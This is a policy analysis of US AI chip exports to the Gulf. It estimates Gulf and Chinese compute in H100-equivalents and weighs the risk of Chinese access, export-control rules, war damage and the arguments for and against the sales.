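ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents of computing power abroad by April 2026. Published counts of American accelerators in Saudi Arabia and the UAE add up to only about 10,000. The actual total is higher, because G42 and HUMAIN have not disclosed how many chips they have received. But most of the computing power at issue in the dispute over Gulf sales has not been built yet.

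### American chips in the Gulf

The H100-equivalents here compare chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, following Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s by this measure, or 3.8 by total processing performance (TPP), which uses the GB300's 4-bit speed. Switching to TPP can therefore raise a Gulf total by about half.

KAUST has the equivalent of about 2,900 H100s in Shaheen III and Orix. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (about 6,800 H100s) in the UAE, and US licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. MBZUAI's campus machines had the equivalent of fewer than 200 H100s in 2023. Chips without a published count include G42's "first batch", HUMAIN's first Blackwells and Aramco's SuperPODs. HUMAIN also has AMD accelerators serving customers in Saudi Arabia, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure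 goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

The largest plan is for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called its 1-gigawatt first phase the largest such deployment outside the United States. That phase includes Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other companies. The whole campus could eventually hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. One B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

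By December 2026 G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the UAE-US AI campus and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts would support 70,000 GB300 chips at Just Security's ratio of 35,000 per 100 megawatts, or 100,000 chips at the ratio of 500,000 per gigawatt used by Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute.

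| Stage | Chips | H100-equivalents | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, with a published count | KAUST, Microsoft and MBZUAI | About 10,000 | Counts date from 2023 to 2026 |
| Installed, without a published count | G42, HUMAIN and Aramco | Unknown | Could be several times the row above |
| Approved, September 2025 | Microsoft, equivalent of 60,400 A100s | 19,000 | Some may already be installed |
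| Approved, November 2025 | G42 and HUMAIN, 35,000 GB300s each | 177,000 | Half as much if they share one total |
| In commissioning, December 2026 | Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | 180,000 to 250,000 when full | Calculated from electricity use |
| Announced, October 2026 | HUMAIN and Nvidia, about 27,000 chips | At least 68,000 | Faster chips due in 2027 would add more |
| Announced, May 2025 | Abu Dhabi campus, up to 2.5 million B200s | 6.3 million | Many years from completion |

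These rows overlap, so they can't be added together. For example, G42 may put its approved chips in the Stargate buildings.

Some published rankings mix planned chips with installed ones. Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, credits the UAE with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as fast as about 120 H100s, and the total would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million for the whole world, so the figure must include unbuilt computing power.

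Electricity figures can also be a poor guide to AI computing power. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and their neighbours had about a gigawatt of data centres installed or under construction at the end of 2024, but *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) notes that most of it was for conventional cloud services rather than AI.

### China's other sources of computing power

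ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, about a seventh of the world's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
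| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| Later addition: licensed chips sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 60,000 to 96,000 | Calculated below from revenue |

The figures in the first two rows come largely from company reports and sales data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) similarly found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented chips. ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI, so the two sources are not independent.

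The other two rows are much less certain. For rentals, ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known or suspected cluster, allowed for undiscovered ones and ran a simulation that drew random values from those ranges. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) used the chips that cloud companies own and the rentals that journalists have reported to estimate between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and thought the lower figure more likely. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and also arrived at 2.8 million. By the article's own account, that estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, so the match is only modest support.

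In 2026, US policy changed legal purchases more than any of China's other sources of computing power. On 15 January, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

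The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions. The seller must show that exports will not delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The application must also list any remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in China or certain other countries.

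The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Gulf company wants to re-export an H200 to China, or if a Chinese company wants one for its own data centre in Riyadh. ByteDance therefore has a better chance of a licence for an H200 in Beijing than for the same chip in Saudi Arabia.

In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but that H200 deliveries were negligible. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, while King had reported a cap of 75,000 per customer. James adds that most of each allowance must stay outside mainland China.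 This appears to conflict with BIS's presumption against Chinese-owned sites abroad, although BIS can make exceptions in individual cases.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, that would be 60,000 to 96,000 H200s, each as fast as one H100 at peak. The number would be lower if the revenue included other equipment. Even so, China probably gained more computing power from one quarter of lawful sales than the entire published count for the Gulf represents.

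The sales may not continue. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

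As long as direct sales of H200s to China continue, Chinese firms have less reason to obtain the chips through the Gulf. Those sales have less effect on demand for GB300s, which G42 and HUMAIN can buy but China cannot under the January policy.

### If 5 or 20 percent of Gulf capacity served Chinese users

No public evidence shows what share, if any, of Gulf computing serves Chinese users, so the shares here are illustrations rather than estimates. The middle row assumes that every chip in the 2025 approvals listed above has been installed, and the last row assumes that the Abu Dhabi campus has reached its full planned size.

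| Gulf capacity, in H100-equivalents | 5 percent | 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, the published count | 500 | 2,000 |
| 200,000, with the 2025 approvals | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 6.3 million, the full Abu Dhabi campus | 315,000 | 1.26 million |

Based on the published count, even the higher share would add less than 0.1 percent to China's 2.8 million. Including the 2025 approvals, the gain would be between 0.4 and 1.4 percent. Tencent obtained nearly as much as the upper figure through a single $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

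The 20 percent share of the full campus would be more than all the computing power ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies now rent abroad, but China's other sources will also have grown by the time the campus is complete.

A small share of the national total can matter if the chips are in one place. A developer with 40,000 H100-equivalents in a single cluster, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could do as much computation in about a year as went into training xAI's Grok 4. The same chips divided among hundreds of companies would mostly run existing models or train small ones.

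The November 2026 rule on remote access also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent without a licence. The threshold is 200 GB300s at a site or group of linked sites. The 10,000 H100-equivalents in the middle row are about 4,000 GB300s, so providers would have to spread them over about twenty unlinked data centres to avoid needing a licence. A Chinese share of even 5 percent would therefore require licences, rentals spread that widely, or evasion.

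### Late approvals and Iranian strikes

Licensing was the first cause of delay, since the approvals for G42 and HUMAIN came six months after the Gulf agreements of May 2025. Soliman argued in January 2026 that such delays are expensive because chips lose value as faster ones appear. He asked the Commerce Department to publish a delivery timetable and its security requirements so companies could plan their data centres around them.

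War caused the next delay. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states. Data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among the first targets, Just Security reported, and Amazon's servers in the two countries were still offline in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening Stargate UAE. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again.

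The war weakened one of the UAE's main advantages, its speed of construction. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months there and 24 in the United States. Just Security describes a financial model that adds six months to construction, 10 percent to building costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance of 0.5 percent of the investment, or $50 million a year for a $10 billion project. Under these assumptions, described there as relatively conservative, returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States.

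Construction has nevertheless continued. HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt Saudi campus, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The site is on the Red Sea, on the far side of the country from Iran. In the UAE, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate should start operating before the end of the year.

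However, Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that the country is replacing the planned single ten-square-mile campus with smaller, fortified sites. This would limit the damage from any one strike but give inspectors more places to visit. It could also make the November rule harder to apply, because officials would have to decide which sites count as linked.

The delays leave fewer American chips in the Gulf for China to rent or divert. They could also make Gulf operators more tempted to accept Chinese customers if the war keeps American customers away and leaves expensive chips idle.

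### The case against large sales

Andrew Leber, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy argued against the sales in Just Security in July 2026, after BIS exempted G42 and other approved buyers in the UAE from licensing. They warned that the exemption had ended the limits on remote Chinese use of Emirati data centres. Since the November rule, their objection has applied mainly to smaller rentals and to customers who hide their Chinese owners.

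They also argued that Washington had given up much of its oversight. With fewer licence applications and conditions, US officials know less about who is using the chips and how well the sites protect them. This matters for model weights as well as hardware. If an American developer runs its best model in Abu Dhabi, an intruder who copies the weights gets the result of a huge training run without using any Gulf chips. The illustration above does not include this kind of gain.

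Another concern was that the exemption weakened US bargaining power. When each large purchase needed a licence, the US government could ask for something in return for granting it. Leber and his co-authors saw no new Emirati security commitment in exchange for the exemption.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* had suggested that the United States might ask Gulf states to limit their investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and to move government services off Chinese clouds. Aramco's venture capital arm had joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024, and the Emirati government's TAMM platform for public services ran on Tencent's cloud. Lawfare also reports that control of the Chinese investments that G42 gave up went to a new vehicle controlled by the same national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun.

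*Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, adds that such sales are almost impossible to reverse, since Washington cannot easily recover chips after delivery. But Washington has lost only part of its bargaining power, because the buyers will want faster chips within a few years, and BIS can withdraw G42's exemption or change the UAE's status.

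The Iranian strikes made the physical risk to Gulf data centres clearer. A company that depends on one could lose service for months, as Amazon's customers there did. The attacks also increased the cost of defending sites that both governments might come to regard as critical.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also objected in 2025 that if American companies can build quickly in the Gulf, they may put less pressure on Washington to speed up permits and power supplies at home. The war has made this less likely for now.

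### The case for large sales

Soliman sees the contest with China as a long one in which the side with more computing power will produce better AI. On this view, the United States should add data centres in friendly countries as well as at home. Gulf states have money, land and cheap energy, and American cloud companies could use sites there to serve customers in Asia and Africa. A separate Middle East Institute paper calls Gulf capacity a "force multiplier" for American AI against the spread of Chinese technology.

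The planned division of chips gives this argument some support. Under the preliminary agreement of May 2025, the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. If every chip were a B200, the American companies' share would provide as much computing power as about a million H100s each year.

Gulf data centres add more to total American computing capacity when electricity is scarce than when chips are. If American companies can get chips but not enough electricity at home, a site in Abu Dhabi lets them use chips that would otherwise sit idle, provided the site can operate safely. If chips are scarce, the site mostly takes them from somewhere else. The UAE's 500,000 chips would be about 8 percent of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

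US officials have also played down the danger of leakage. In Riyadh in May 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "not a risk" that American technology would reach the wrong hands through a friend like Saudi Arabia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called such fears naive, according to RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms*. OpenAI had a direct interest in the sales as a partner in Stargate UAE. Sacks's claim is too strong even if the Saudi government is sincere, because the Columbia centre points out that a transfer need not be intentional. The technology could still leak through theft or a dishonest customer.

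A more careful version of the argument is that dependence on American suppliers gives Washington influence. G42 and HUMAIN have promised to avoid Huawei equipment, which shows that access to chips can change what a company buys.

### Could Huawei supply the Gulf instead?

Trump administration officials justified the 2025 agreements partly by claiming that China would sell AI chips to the Gulf if the United States did not. Huawei probably does not make enough chips to supply the Gulf on the scale planned in those agreements.

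Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output for the year. The UAE alone plans to import 500,000 chips a year, which would equal about 1.25 million H100s in computing power, more than Huawei could supply even if it sold nothing in China.

A smaller order is more realistic. A tenth of Huawei's 2026 production would equal the 35,000 GB300s that the United States approved for G42. But Huawei would have to take those chips from Chinese customers, and by August 2026 it had not completed an Ascend sale abroad.

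Memory is the main obstacle to making more Chinese AI chips. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips, and Chinese manufacturers produce little of it. Huawei has relied heavily on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If China also smuggled in ten times its own supply in 2028, the figure would rise only to about 11 percent.

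Huawei is more competitive at running finished models than at training new ones. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chatbot answers, and the Ascend 950DT, due in late 2026, has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. If it also costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, a buyer gets the same bandwidth per dollar. But Epoch AI expects only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026.

Refusing to sell American chips to the Gulf could still help Chinese companies in other ways. After Washington tightened its rules in late 2023, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few restrictions on their use, according to ECFR. A ministry can adopt a Chinese cloud service or a free Chinese model without importing an Ascend chip. The claim that Chinese chips would replace American ones is therefore weak in the near term, but the United States could lose software and cloud business.

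### Have the sales kept Chinese companies out?

Chinese technology companies expanded in Saudi Arabia after the United States approved chip exports to HUMAIN in November 2025. BytePlus agreed to offer cloud services there, Tencent added capacity, and HUMAIN commissioned a model from MiniMax.

These events contradict the claim that American chip sales keep Chinese companies out of the Gulf. The sales have done little to stop Chinese cloud services, models and investment, though they seem to have helped keep Chinese accelerators out of the largest projects. Neither G42 nor HUMAIN has reported buying Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's failure to sell them elsewhere suggests that many customers prefer Nvidia if they can get it.

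Washington could ask for more in return for chips, but demanding that Saudi Arabia remove Tencent and Alibaba would affect banks, shops and ministries that have no connection to American accelerators. Lawfare considers a full break with Chinese AI unrealistic and recommends specific requests instead, such as moving sensitive government services to American clouds.

### Why Gulf governments deal with both powers

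Gulf rulers want AI to give them income and influence when oil no longer does. The Middle East Institute (2026) argues that a country offering both cheap energy and large-scale computing will have more bargaining power with its partners. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export.

AI also suits the Gulf states' economies. Alexander points out that these states rely heavily on low-skilled foreign workers, some of whom AI could replace, and that data centres create demand for the region's energy. The six Gulf monarchies sent $313 billion of capital abroad in 2024, equal to 13 percent of their combined economic output, and can pay for projects that more indebted governments cannot afford.

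Security is one reason for Gulf states to choose American partners. If OpenAI and Microsoft depend on data centres there, Washington may be more willing to defend the Gulf. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor that "AI is the mother of all insurance policies". So far in the war, though, American data centres have not deterred Iran, and some have become targets.

China is one of the Gulf's largest trading partners, and some of the money that Gulf states have promised to invest in the United States comes from selling oil to China. Chinese technology companies also offer lower prices and a second source of supply if Washington changes its policy, as it did in 2023. ECFR describes the Gulf states' aim as a neutral hub where companies from rival countries can all work. The London think tank RUSI finds that many Gulf governments would rather balance the two powers than choose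 between them.

A Gulf government can do business with both the United States and China without secretly giving China access to American chips. It can buy accelerators from Nvidia, buy cloud services from Tencent and invest in both countries, and keep the three activities separate. This becomes risky for Washington if the same company does all three, or if a ruler wants to reward a Chinese partner with something the partner cannot get elsewhere.

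### China's objection to the controls

China's government objects that the United States uses national security as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry, and that US export controls disrupt trade between other countries. The second complaint applies to the Gulf, where an American rule can require a licence for a deal between a Saudi seller and a Chinese customer.

BIS's wording partly supports the first. BIS justifies the controls by military and surveillance risks, but its January 2026 policy also cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". The policy's conditions are partly meant to stop the buyer's country from overtaking the United States in computing power. American officials would reply that the two aims are connected, because the same computing power can support weapons and intelligence work. China can still reasonably regard a limit on its total computing power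 as a limit on its economy.

Beijing was restrained in public about the 2025 Gulf agreements. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy noted that it had reacted very differently when other countries broke with Chinese technology companies. It may not have wanted to offend major oil suppliers, or it may have seen little to protest while Chinese cloud companies were still welcome there.

Beijing objects more strongly to rules aimed at Chinese companies, including the US warning about Ascend chips and the November limits on remote access. It also restricts American chips, so ByteDance and Tencent needed its permission as well as Washington's to import their H200s.
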